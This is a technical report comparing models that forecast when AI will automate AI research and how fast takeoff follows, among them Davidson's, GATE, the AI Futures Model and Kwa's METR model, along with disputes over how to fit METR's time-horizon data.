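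The condition α > β applies once AI does all the research. Before then, people still do some of it, and they can hold up the rest. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks that each take ten hours, one after another. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes ten hours instead of 100. The speed-up is tenfold, and making the AI even better at those nine tasks adds nothing. This is Amdahl's law, and it gives the formula that Kwa uses for labour uplift, where f is the fraction of the work that AI does:

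speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

If the AI takes one hour for each of its nine tasks, the project takes 19 hours and the speed-up is only 5.3.

The same formula applies to a team. If 100 researchers share ten tasks equally and AI takes over five, the team can put 20 people on each remaining task instead of ten, which doubles its output. But if the researchers can't switch tasks, and the project needs all ten tasks in fixed proportions, the five human tasks proceed no faster than before and automating the other five doesn't increase output.

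Amdahl's law assumes that more of one task can't make up for less of another. In practice it often can, up to a point. A team with unlimited coding but few good ideas can try out many mediocre ones. Economists represent this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

combined labour = (average of T^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

T is the amount of labour on each task. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well plentiful labour on one task makes up for scarce labour on another. Substitution gets easier as ρ rises towards zero. In the limit as ρ falls towards minus infinity, substitution is impossible and Amdahl's law holds exactly.

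*GATE* gives an example with ρ = −0.5 in which a third of the tasks receive unlimited labour. Infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so those tasks contribute nothing to the average. The others still contribute 1 each, so the average falls to two-thirds, and (2/3)^(−2) is 2.25. Combined labour therefore rises 2.25-fold, even though nobody works harder or changes task. The table extends the example to other values of ρ and to the case where displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

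| Substitution between tasks | Displaced workers leave | Displaced workers switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| ρ = −2 | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| ρ = −0.65 | 1.87 | 2.80 |
| ρ = −0.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 |

Kwa assumes no substitution, to be deliberately cautious, and the AI Futures Model uses roughly −2 for coding. GATE's default for the whole economy is −0.65, but users can set it anywhere from −5 to −0.2. Over that range, the gain when displaced workers leave ranges from 8% to 7.6-fold.

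The differences grow as automation proceeds. When AI does 99% of the tasks and people concentrate on the last 1%, combined labour rises 100-fold with no substitution but nearly 120,000-fold with ρ = −0.65. A value of ρ taken from the whole economy may well be wrong for AI research, but the comparison shows that a model's forecast can depend heavily on an assumption that hardly matters while AI does only a small part of the work.

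### Labour and computing power

Another possible bottleneck is the supply of chips for experiments. The formula R = L^α × C^ζ, known as Cobb-Douglas, implies that a company can always compensate for scarce chips with enough researchers. A CES function with negative ρ instead limits how much additional researchers can compensate, because they eventually lack the chips to run their experiments.

The next table compares Cobb-Douglas and CES, with computing power fixed and labour initially accounting for 30% of research input. The Cobb-Douglas formula is then R = L^0.3 × C^0.7, and the CES formula is R = (0.3 × L^ρ + 0.7 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ). Each entry is the factor by which research input rises.

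| Labour rises by a factor of | 10 | 100 | 1 million | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 2.0 | 4.0 | 63 | no limit |
| CES, ρ = −0.15 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| CES, ρ = −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With ten times the labour, the three formulas give similar answers, and it would be hard to choose between them using the records of real companies. With a million times the labour, the answers range from 2 to 63. In a software intelligence explosion, labour grows enormously while computing power does not, so a forecaster has to rely on the formula where it is least certain.

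The AI Futures Model's median setting is ρ = −0.15. According to Kwa, Eli Lifland preferred this to Cobb-Douglas because Cobb-Douglas implies that infinite computing power would yield infinite progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, since a company with infinite computing power might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. He also argues that the choice has little effect on his forecast, because the ratio of effective labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models. This argument is reasonable for a model of timelines but much weaker for a model of what happens after AI takes over the research.

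CES also changes the condition for acceleration. α is constant under Cobb-Douglas, but under CES with a negative ρ, the effective α falls as labour grows, because each additional researcher contributes less when computing power is the constraint. In the middle row of the table, the effective α starts at 0.3. If β is 0.25, α is initially above β and software progress accelerates. Once AI labour reaches about five times its starting level, α falls below β and progress slows, even if software is still far from its physical limits. If hardware stays fixed and ρ is negative, progress must eventually slow for any positive β.

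### Davidson's full takeoff model

To forecast a date, a model also needs to connect effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model did this in a way that later models have borrowed. It starts with an estimate, based on comparisons with the human brain, of the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all the tasks. It then estimates the smaller amount needed to train an AI that can do 20% of them. The difference between these two amounts is the effective compute gap.

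*GATE* adopts a simplified version in which automation rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that full automation needs a training run of 10^36 operations, the gap is six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million), and AI does 10% of tasks to begin with. Automation then stays at 10% up to 10^30 operations, and every further tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points:

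| Effective compute | 10^30 | 10^31 | 10^32 | 10^33 | 10^34 | 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Speed-up under Amdahl's law | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

The share rises steadily, but the speed-up grows by larger and larger steps. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa estimates it does now, crossing this gap takes 5.4 years before counting any feedback. A gap of three orders of magnitude would take 2.7 years. The width of the gap largely determines how abrupt the takeoff is, and when it ends depends mostly on the estimate of the full requirement.

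In Davidson's model, as the AI Futures Project describes it, total research input depends on the automated share and on the computing power available for running AIs and for experiments. An equation like the one at the start of this section gives the resulting improvement in software, which allows more automation. AI also automates hardware research, so chips improve faster.

With Davidson's own settings, the model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), here an AI that can do all the tasks, in 2040. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast, made three years earlier, was 2050. She estimated the training requirement in the same way but included no speed-up from AI doing research. That feedback loop makes the predicted date earlier, though other settings may account for some of the ten-year difference. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed.

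This approach estimates the requirement from comparisons with the brain, without using the abilities of existing AI systems. That was a sensible starting point when no benchmark covered a wide enough range of abilities to extrapolate, but the estimate depends on how efficiently a computer could learn what a brain learns, which nobody knows. The AI Futures Project thinks that these forecasts have held up surprisingly well but that benchmarks now provide better evidence, so it sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

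### GATE and the wider economy

Davidson's model concentrates on AI research, and *GATE* adds the rest of the economy. In *GATE*, the world's output rises as AI does more tasks. Part of that output goes into chips, hardware research and software research, which produce more capable AI. Neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model includes this feedback loop.

GATE's inputs include initial world output (about $110 trillion), the labour force, the capital stock, the training requirement for full automation, the gap, and the returns to research. It outputs yearly paths for economic growth, consumption, investment, the largest training run, and the share of tasks that AI performs. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with median settings.

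GATE handles research differently from the other models. In place of labour and computing power, its equation uses the amount of money I that the world invests in software research:

S'/S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here φ corresponds to β, λ measures the returns to spending, and θ is a constant that fits the equation to current growth. A similar equation describes hardware efficiency, with a default λ of 0.14, so doubling the hardware research budget makes efficiency grow only about 10% faster.

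GATE doesn't track AI researchers, although the AI Futures Project groups it with Davidson's model as one that represents the automation of AI research. In GATE, AI speeds up research by making the world richer, so that it can spend more. If spending stayed constant and φ were positive, software progress would slow down however capable AI became. GATE can therefore produce very rapid economic growth, but not a software intelligence explosion in which a company's AIs improve their own software on a fixed budget. The GATE paper defends this choice on the grounds that money becomes a better measure of research input as AI replaces human researchers. That may be true if the price of AI labour falls as software improves and the equation reflects this, but with a fixed λ the equation doesn't reflect it.

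The model treats computing power in much more detail. Better software immediately benefits every existing chip, while better hardware designs benefit only new ones. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Expanding the stock quickly costs disproportionately more because factories take years to build. The model also caps total computing power, based on how much heat the Earth could dissipate.

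In GATE, AI developers can also make up for less training by using more computing power to run a model, which sometimes lets it solve harder problems. GATE estimates that a 10- to 100-fold increase in the computing power used to run a model can replace a tenfold increase in training. In the example with the six-order gap, running a 10^33-operation model with 100 times as much computing power could let it do as much as a 10^34-operation one, raising the automated share from 55% to 70%. However, the extra computing power would be expensive, and the substitution works only over a few orders of magnitude.

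An imaginary planner makes all investment decisions to maximize people's consumption over time. In the basic version, this planner knows exactly how much automation each level of computing power will bring. Real investors don't know this, and they can't collect all the benefits of their research because competitors copy it. For both reasons, the planner in the basic version probably invests too much too early. Optional settings lower the returns the planner expects from research or make the planner learn gradually whether full automation is possible.

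GATE leaves out possible shortages of training data and doesn't distinguish office work from physical work, where AI has progressed more slowly. These omissions make its forecasts too fast. It also leaves out productivity gains from discoveries AI makes in other fields, which makes its forecasts too slow. According to the paper, this could make its estimates of AI's economic effects excessively conservative. Nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel out, so the 2034 date is less solid than the model's economic detail might suggest.

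### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought starts only once AI has taken over AI research and leaves out the economy, so it needs no training requirement or automation gap. Its inputs include the initial boost from replacing human researchers and the returns to research, r, and its output is the path of software progress after that point. Its main result is a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

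That figure depends on both r and the size of the initial boost, but whether progress accelerates after the boost depends only on r. The central estimate of r is 1.2, the same as in the example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale (so that 0.5 to 1 is as likely as 1 to 2), there is a 58% chance that it exceeds 1. Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance of acceleration at about 50%, citing a range of 0.5 to 2 that allows for limited computing power for experiments. The same calculation for that range gives exactly 50%.

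The model assumes a fixed amount of computing power, whereas the AI Futures Model lets it grow during the takeoff. The AI Futures Project also objects to the model's focus on how much computing power software improvements save. It expects that a software intelligence explosion would come mainly from AI getting better at choosing experiments, so it builds its own model around that skill.

Davidson and colleagues also distinguish two feedback loops in hardware. AI could design better chips, and AI with robots could build more of them. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots and factories, so r is about 1 for chip production even without new ideas. If the robots also help to improve robot technology, r rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although innovation has more than made up for past shortages.

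When several loops operate together, their values of r add up. If r were 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip design, neither loop alone would make progress accelerate, but the two together would, with an r of 1.2. Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% if chip production is included.

These probabilities are rough judgements, and they assume that neither regulation nor deliberate human caution slows anything down. The loops also aren't independent, because r will be lower for all of them if research depends on things that extra intelligence can't speed up. Hardware loops take longer to start, because companies have to manufacture better chips before they can use them, and factories for those chips typically take around two years to go from construction to production. If software progress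 fizzles out, takeoff could still accelerate through hardware, but it would take years to build up and require a lot of visible construction.

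## A detailed takeoff model and its simplified version

The AI Futures Model combines most of the equations in the last section and adds a variable for the research taste of whoever chooses the experiments. Thomas Kwa's model keeps the core equations but drops research taste and much of the other detail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so comparing the two shows how much the extra detail affects the forecast.

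The AI Futures Project divides future progress into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, ending with the Automated Coder. In the second, its research taste catches up with that of the best human researchers, making it a Superhuman AI Researcher that can do all AI research without people. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The same equations apply throughout, but different parts of them matter most at each stage.

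### Automating coding

In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of effective compute. The December 2025 version sets that level by extending METR's time horizon trend.

Automating coding speeds up research much less than it speeds up coding. The model takes the square root of coding labour, so a hundred times as many coders finish a project only ten times as fast. It then combines coding with computing power for experiments in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which limits the speed-up from even unlimited coding labour. The developers are very unsure of this limit, and their 90% range runs from twofold to about 200-fold.

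### Research taste and full feedback

Research taste covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model it multiplies everything else:

research effort = taste × rate of experiments

Doubling taste doubles research effort. Doubling the number of coders raises it by at most about 40%, and by less when chips are scarce.

Lifland's December settings give the median researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand a taste of 3.7. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and the company replaces each researcher whose taste is worse than the AI's. Average taste rises slowly at first, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and then faster as it overtakes the rest.

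Once AI does all the research, better software improves its taste, which in turn speeds up software research. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by 2^m. With chips fixed and no further gains from coding, the growth rate of software is then proportional to

S^(m−β)

This is the condition from the last section with m in place of α. With Lifland's median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so if only taste improves, each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before. These values are very uncertain, though, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Takeoff can still be quick without one, because the model lets the company keep adding chips.

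The model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 with Lifland's settings and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Both then pushed their own forecasts to later dates to allow for things the model leaves out. The model measures takeoff as the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. In Lifland's simulations, the median takeoff was about five years, with 26% of cases taking less than a year and 43% less than three years.

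Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, looked into why a later Automated Coder usually comes with a slower takeoff. When he delayed the Automated Coder to January 2040 by making horizon doublings harder, takeoff lasted four years and two months. It lasted exactly as long when he instead delayed the Automated Coder to December 2039 by lengthening the current doubling time. His explanation is that computing power grows more slowly in the model by 2040, so the Automated Coder's arrival date affects takeoff more than the cause of the delay does.

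### Which numbers come from data

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The current doubling time of the horizon comes from METR's measurements. The rate at which AI's research taste improves comes from data on how fast AI has passed through the human range in other skills, but research taste may not follow the same pattern. A survey with only twelve responses supports the assumption about how taste varies among people.

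Forecasters have to use judgement to set the time horizon an Automated Coder needs and to decide whether later doublings get easier. They also have to judge how much unlimited coding labour would help, since no company has ever had it. Kwa finds the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary.

The date of the Automated Coder depends mostly on the horizon parameters, while the length of takeoff depends most on how fast AI's taste improves. The takeoff forecast therefore has less empirical support. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameters, and that he expected little such evidence within a year.

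### Why the forecast moved by three to five years

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project used a cruder model for *AI 2027*. Its main milestone was a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. With median settings, the April model put this milestone in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The December model put it in December 2031. The developers broke down the roughly five-year difference between the superexponential forecast and the December model's forecast as follows.

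| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments require computing power | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the April settings implied.

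The largest item partly corrects the April model, which ignored that ideas get harder to find and so implied that an AI that doubled the pace of research would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. In Jones's equation with β = 0.5, permanently doubling research input speeds up growth only until software is four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year, that gain equals about ten months of progress.

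The April model also gave too much uplift to AIs that fell short of a superhuman coder. About half of this excess came from a bug, and the rest came from an optimistic interpolation between present AIs and the superhuman coder. Most of the delay in the forecast came from better modelling, though someone who saw only the two dates might have attributed it to disappointing AI progress in 2025.

### Kwa's two equations

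Kwa wrote his model for METR in about 15 hours, and it fits in two lines:

S' = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

The first equation is the research equation from the last section, with human labour L concentrated on the share of tasks that AI can't do. The second gives f, the share that AI can do, as an S-curve in effective compute (C × S). E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply f rises.

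| Parameter | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| α as a share of α + ζ | 12% to 35% |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The range for 1/v means that raising automation from 50% to 73% could take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Kwa draws each uncertain value independently from a triangular distribution, in which values become steadily less likely towards the ends of the range.

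A rough calculation with the middle of each range shows where his date comes from. The mid-range figures in this section are this report's own. If AI did 37.5% of the work in January 2026, the ratio of automated to human work was 0.6. At 99% automation the ratio is 99, or 165 times as high. With 1/v at 2.85, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. At the current growth rate of 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until September 2031.

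Kwa's own median is late 2032, although he gives it as mid-2032 elsewhere in the same note. His median is later than the rough estimate mainly because he assumes that hiring and computing power grow more slowly from 2029. The feedback loop has a small effect on this date. In a simulation with mid-range values, keeping AI's help at its January 2026 level delays 99% automation by less than a year.

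Most of Kwa's simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Software becomes at least 1,000 times as efficient, and Kwa gives the upper figure as 10 million in one place and 100 million in another. Most of the growth in research output comes from chips, not AI uplift. With mid-range values, output rises about 600-fold by 2035. Computing power grows almost 1,000-fold, which multiplies output by about 115. Automation since January 2026 multiplies effective labour about 170-fold but multiplies output by only three, because α is so low.

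The date is most sensitive to β and v. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median date only to 2034, and 1/v has to exceed 3.6 to move it to 2036. The split between α and ζ has little effect because labour and computing power both grow quickly.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That seems too strong, because his ranges assume that AI was doing at least a quarter of the research work in January 2026. If it was doing 5%, the rough calculation above would give 2034, and allowing for slower growth in staff and computing power from 2029 would move the date to about 2038. Kwa has since said that his overall view is more uncertain than the model's output.

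### What Kwa removed

| | AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for forecasting automation | time horizon trend | estimates of AI's current share of the work and how fast it rises |
| Full automation | possible | never quite reached |
| Substitution between tasks | weak | none |
| AI's speed on tasks it can do | moderate at first, then rising | never a bottleneck |
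| Research taste | separate skill with about six parameters | not represented |
| Labour and computing power | CES | Cobb-Douglas |

Kwa dropped the time horizon because he thinks it is too poorly defined to determine whether its growth is superexponential. He expected estimates of uplift to narrow the forecast more. Ruling out full automation and substitution makes his dates later, as he intended. The Cobb-Douglas production function makes them earlier, and so must the assumption that AI never delays the work.

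### Why Kwa's model cannot explode

Kwa says that growth in his model can't be superexponential unless the inputs grow superexponentially. He attributes this to the S-curve for automation and the absence of research taste. The following derivation, which is this report's and not Kwa's, shows that the S-curve alone isn't enough to prevent superexponential growth.

Rearranging his second equation gives the labour uplift:

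1/(1 − f) = 1 + (C × S/E)^v

When AI does nearly all the work, the 1 on the right hardly matters, and uplift grows in proportion to S^v if chips are fixed. Research input includes this uplift raised to the power α. With human labour also fixed, the growth rate of software is therefore proportional to

S^(αv−β)

Progress accelerates only if αv exceeds β. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and v is at most 1/1.5, or 0.67, so αv is at most about 0.23, which is below his lowest β of 0.3. Even in the most favourable case, each doubling of software takes nearly 5% longer than the one before, and with mid-range values about 50% longer. When AI does less of the work, the feedback is weaker still. More chips and staff can raise the growth rate for a time, but software progress can't keep accelerating on its own.

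If 1/v could be as low as 1, αv would reach 0.35 and the same equations could produce an explosion. Kwa's parameter ranges, not the S-curve, therefore rule out an explosion. Allowing full automation would make little difference, because the exponent would then be α − β, as in the last section, which is at most 0.05 in Kwa's ranges and negative over nearly all of them. The larger model's fastest takeoffs usually depend on improvements in taste, which Kwa leaves out.

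A simpler model can thus assume an answer to a disputed question. Kwa says clearly that his model is for timelines, so the assumption isn't an error on his part, but it means the model isn't evidence against an intelligence explosion.

The simplified model gives a similar arrival date to the larger one. Kwa's milestone covers nearly all AI research, so its closest equivalent in the larger model is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives in 2030 under Kokotajlo's settings. Kwa's date is two to three years later, and most of his simplifications were deliberately cautious. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, because Kwa borrowed the structure from earlier models and based his values partly on theirs. Takeoff speed can't be compared, since only the larger model represents it.

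### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision, which moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time new data were the main reason. The developers switched to METR's newer task suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his median doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. If ten doublings remain on an exponential trend, a cut from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 15 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he requires for the Automated Coder, which accounts for some of the rest of his change.

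In August the method changed considerably, though the dates barely moved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The one they prefer extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI provides no speedup, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028. The full model gives similar results.

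The other addition uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters have to guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, though. The same people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

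The August version also changed the takeoff forecast. It simulates the training of each new leading model, because a company has to train a model before it can benefit from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also changed the research taste parameters in a way that favors faster takeoffs. After seeing preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which was preparing an evaluation of AI's research taste, he raised both the rate at which AI's taste improves and the advantage of top researchers over median ones. The developers also clarified that their forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

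The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Kokotajlo's August settings were the most aggressive in the group, but even they had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. In August he had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the authors now think one will probably arrive in 2027.

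They reached this view partly by keeping only the simulations in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations is February 2027. The median is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because growth from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November is slower than in most of those simulations. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

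The February date deserves little weight. A model that gave the observed speed-up such a low probability may have the wrong structure, and filtering its simulations can't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The speed-up is uncertain too. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

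In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply.

Kwa's model would also have failed to predict a 1.7-fold speed-up. With mid-range parameter values, AI does about 56% of research tasks by November 2026, which raises research output only 1.2-fold. Output rises 1.7-fold only if several parameters are near the favourable ends of their ranges. If METR's estimate is right, Kwa's model underestimated AI's contribution to research for much the same reason as the larger model, since both assume that additional labour has sharply diminishing returns.

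## Whether growth is exponential, faster or levelling off

Anyone who extends METR's time horizon trend, with or without a takeoff model, has to choose a curve for horizons longer than METR can measure. Comparing how well curves fit the existing measurements has so far done little to settle the choice, because curves that give very different forecasts fit about equally well.

### Four curves through the same results

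In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's results with a method from educational testing. METR estimates a horizon for each AI and then fits a line to the horizons, whereas Moss estimates everything together. In Moss's model, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, success depends on the gap between an AI's ability and a task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need to complete the task, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

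Ability can then follow any curve over time. Moss tried four curves and calculated when each would reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The 125-year horizon is roughly what Eli Lifland's settings in the AI Futures Model required for an Automated Coder.

| Ability over time | Numbers to fit | Growth of the horizon | One month (mean date) | 125 years (mean date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
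| Straight line | 2 | exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | 3 | slower or faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | 3 | faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | 4 | levels off | almost never | almost never |

Moss compared the fits using a cross-validation score called ELPD-LOO, which measures how well a model predicts results that it was not fitted to. The method leaves out each result in turn, fits the model to the rest, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the omitted result. If an AI passed a task and the model had given that an 80% chance, the logarithm is −0.22, compared with −0.92 for a 40% chance. The score is the sum of these logarithms over all the results, so higher is better.

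The four scores differ by at most about 6 points. If there were 3,000 results, for example, a 6-point gap would mean that the better model gave the actual outcomes only 0.2% more probability on average. The score is also an easy test of a trend's shape. It measures how well a model predicts a single missing result, when the AI's other results and those of AIs released around the same time already show roughly how able it is. It doesn't test how well the model predicts next year's AI, which is much harder.

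The 95% intervals for when the horizon reaches 125 years run from June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic, so they overlap by less than a year. Both are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

The fitted power law bends upwards, and Moss found no support for a version that bends downwards. But the data are still consistent with a curve that has followed the exponential until now and levels off soon.

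Thomas Kwa replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, whereas Moss had used only the newer task suite, which leaves out the oldest AIs. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older results and refitted all four curves. The scores now differed by at most about 3 points, so the older results did not clearly favour any curve. They did show a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, which no single smooth curve follows well. Two straight lines joined at the kink might fit better, but Moss did not try this. That shape would mean that exponential growth sped up once, rather than that it is still accelerating.

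Moss and METR also disagreed about 80% horizons. In Moss's model, an "80% horizon" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The second horizon is about a tenth as long, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's plot showed about 110 minutes on the first definition and 5 on the second. METR's figure was 42. Moss first claimed that METR's method corresponds to the first definition, but withdrew the claim after Kwa objected. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

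The choice of curve affects distant dates more than this dispute does. Switching from the quadratic to the straight line delays the forecast date of the 125-year horizon at 80% by 34 months with average tasks and 44 months with random ones. Switching from average tasks to random ones delays it by 10 months on the quadratic and 20 months on the straight line.

### An S-curve that has already turned

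Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the case for levelling off. They took METR's horizons for 15 AIs that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted this curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. After the curve's inflection point, the horizon gains fewer minutes each month than the month before. Ge and colleagues put this point at 6 June 2025, while METR, which had also fitted an S-curve, found it far in the future.

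An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must be around three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed that ceiling, with a horizon of 12 hours.

The two inflection dates differ so much largely because the two groups measured error differently. METR works with the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true horizon for both GPT-4 and o3. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the squared error is about 16. The horizon for o3 was about 110 minutes, so the squared error is about 12,100, over 750 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, both predictions are off by one doubling and count equally.

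A fit in minutes is therefore determined almost entirely by the newest AIs. It could put GPT-2's horizon at two minutes with almost no increase in total error, even though that horizon was at most a few seconds and the estimate would be wrong by more than five doublings. It also gives the most weight to the least certain numbers, because METR's errors are proportional and so are largest, in minutes, for the newest AIs. A logarithmic scale is better for judging whether growth is exponential, because that is a question about proportional growth.

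The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These numbers make sense only as squared minutes, which would mean typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The S-curve had a built-in advantage because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, while METR chose the exponential's to minimise a different one. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Moss's comparison is fairer because Moss fitted every curve shape to the same passes and failures. In that comparison, the saturating curve did about as well as the alternatives but no better.

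### Two technologies instead of one

Ge and colleagues also have an explanation for why progress might have looked exponential until now. They divide an AI's capability into the base model and reasoning, meaning the training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. The two multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this model, base and reasoning abilities follow separate S-curves, and reasoning counts only for AIs trained to use it. On this account, base models improved quickly until making them larger became too expensive, and reasoning then drove further improvement, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

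The paper proves a more general result about technologies that multiply each other and level off one after another. With three of them, total capability starts out as the product of three exponentials. It keeps rising quickly for a long time, but its proportional growth rate falls in steps from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 as each technology levels off, so only new technologies can keep growth exponential.

This is a plausible account of how trends end, but growth in METR's horizons sped up in 2024, and the percentage growth rate of the curve in the proof never rises. The fitted model's growth rate can rise, because reasoning starts to contribute partway through. A forecaster who accepts that model still has to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning will follow, which Ge and colleagues say cannot be determined from the data.

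Ge and colleagues compared this model with a version in which base and reasoning both grow exponentially. The exponential version had an error of 2,875, against 204 for the version with S-curves, and they took this as a sign that S-shaped growth is more plausible within their framework. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the exponential version could have had an error of about 340. That was the error of METR's own curve, which the exponential version becomes if the contribution of reasoning is set close to zero. The exponential version had a larger error because they fitted it to passes and failures but measured the error in squared minutes.

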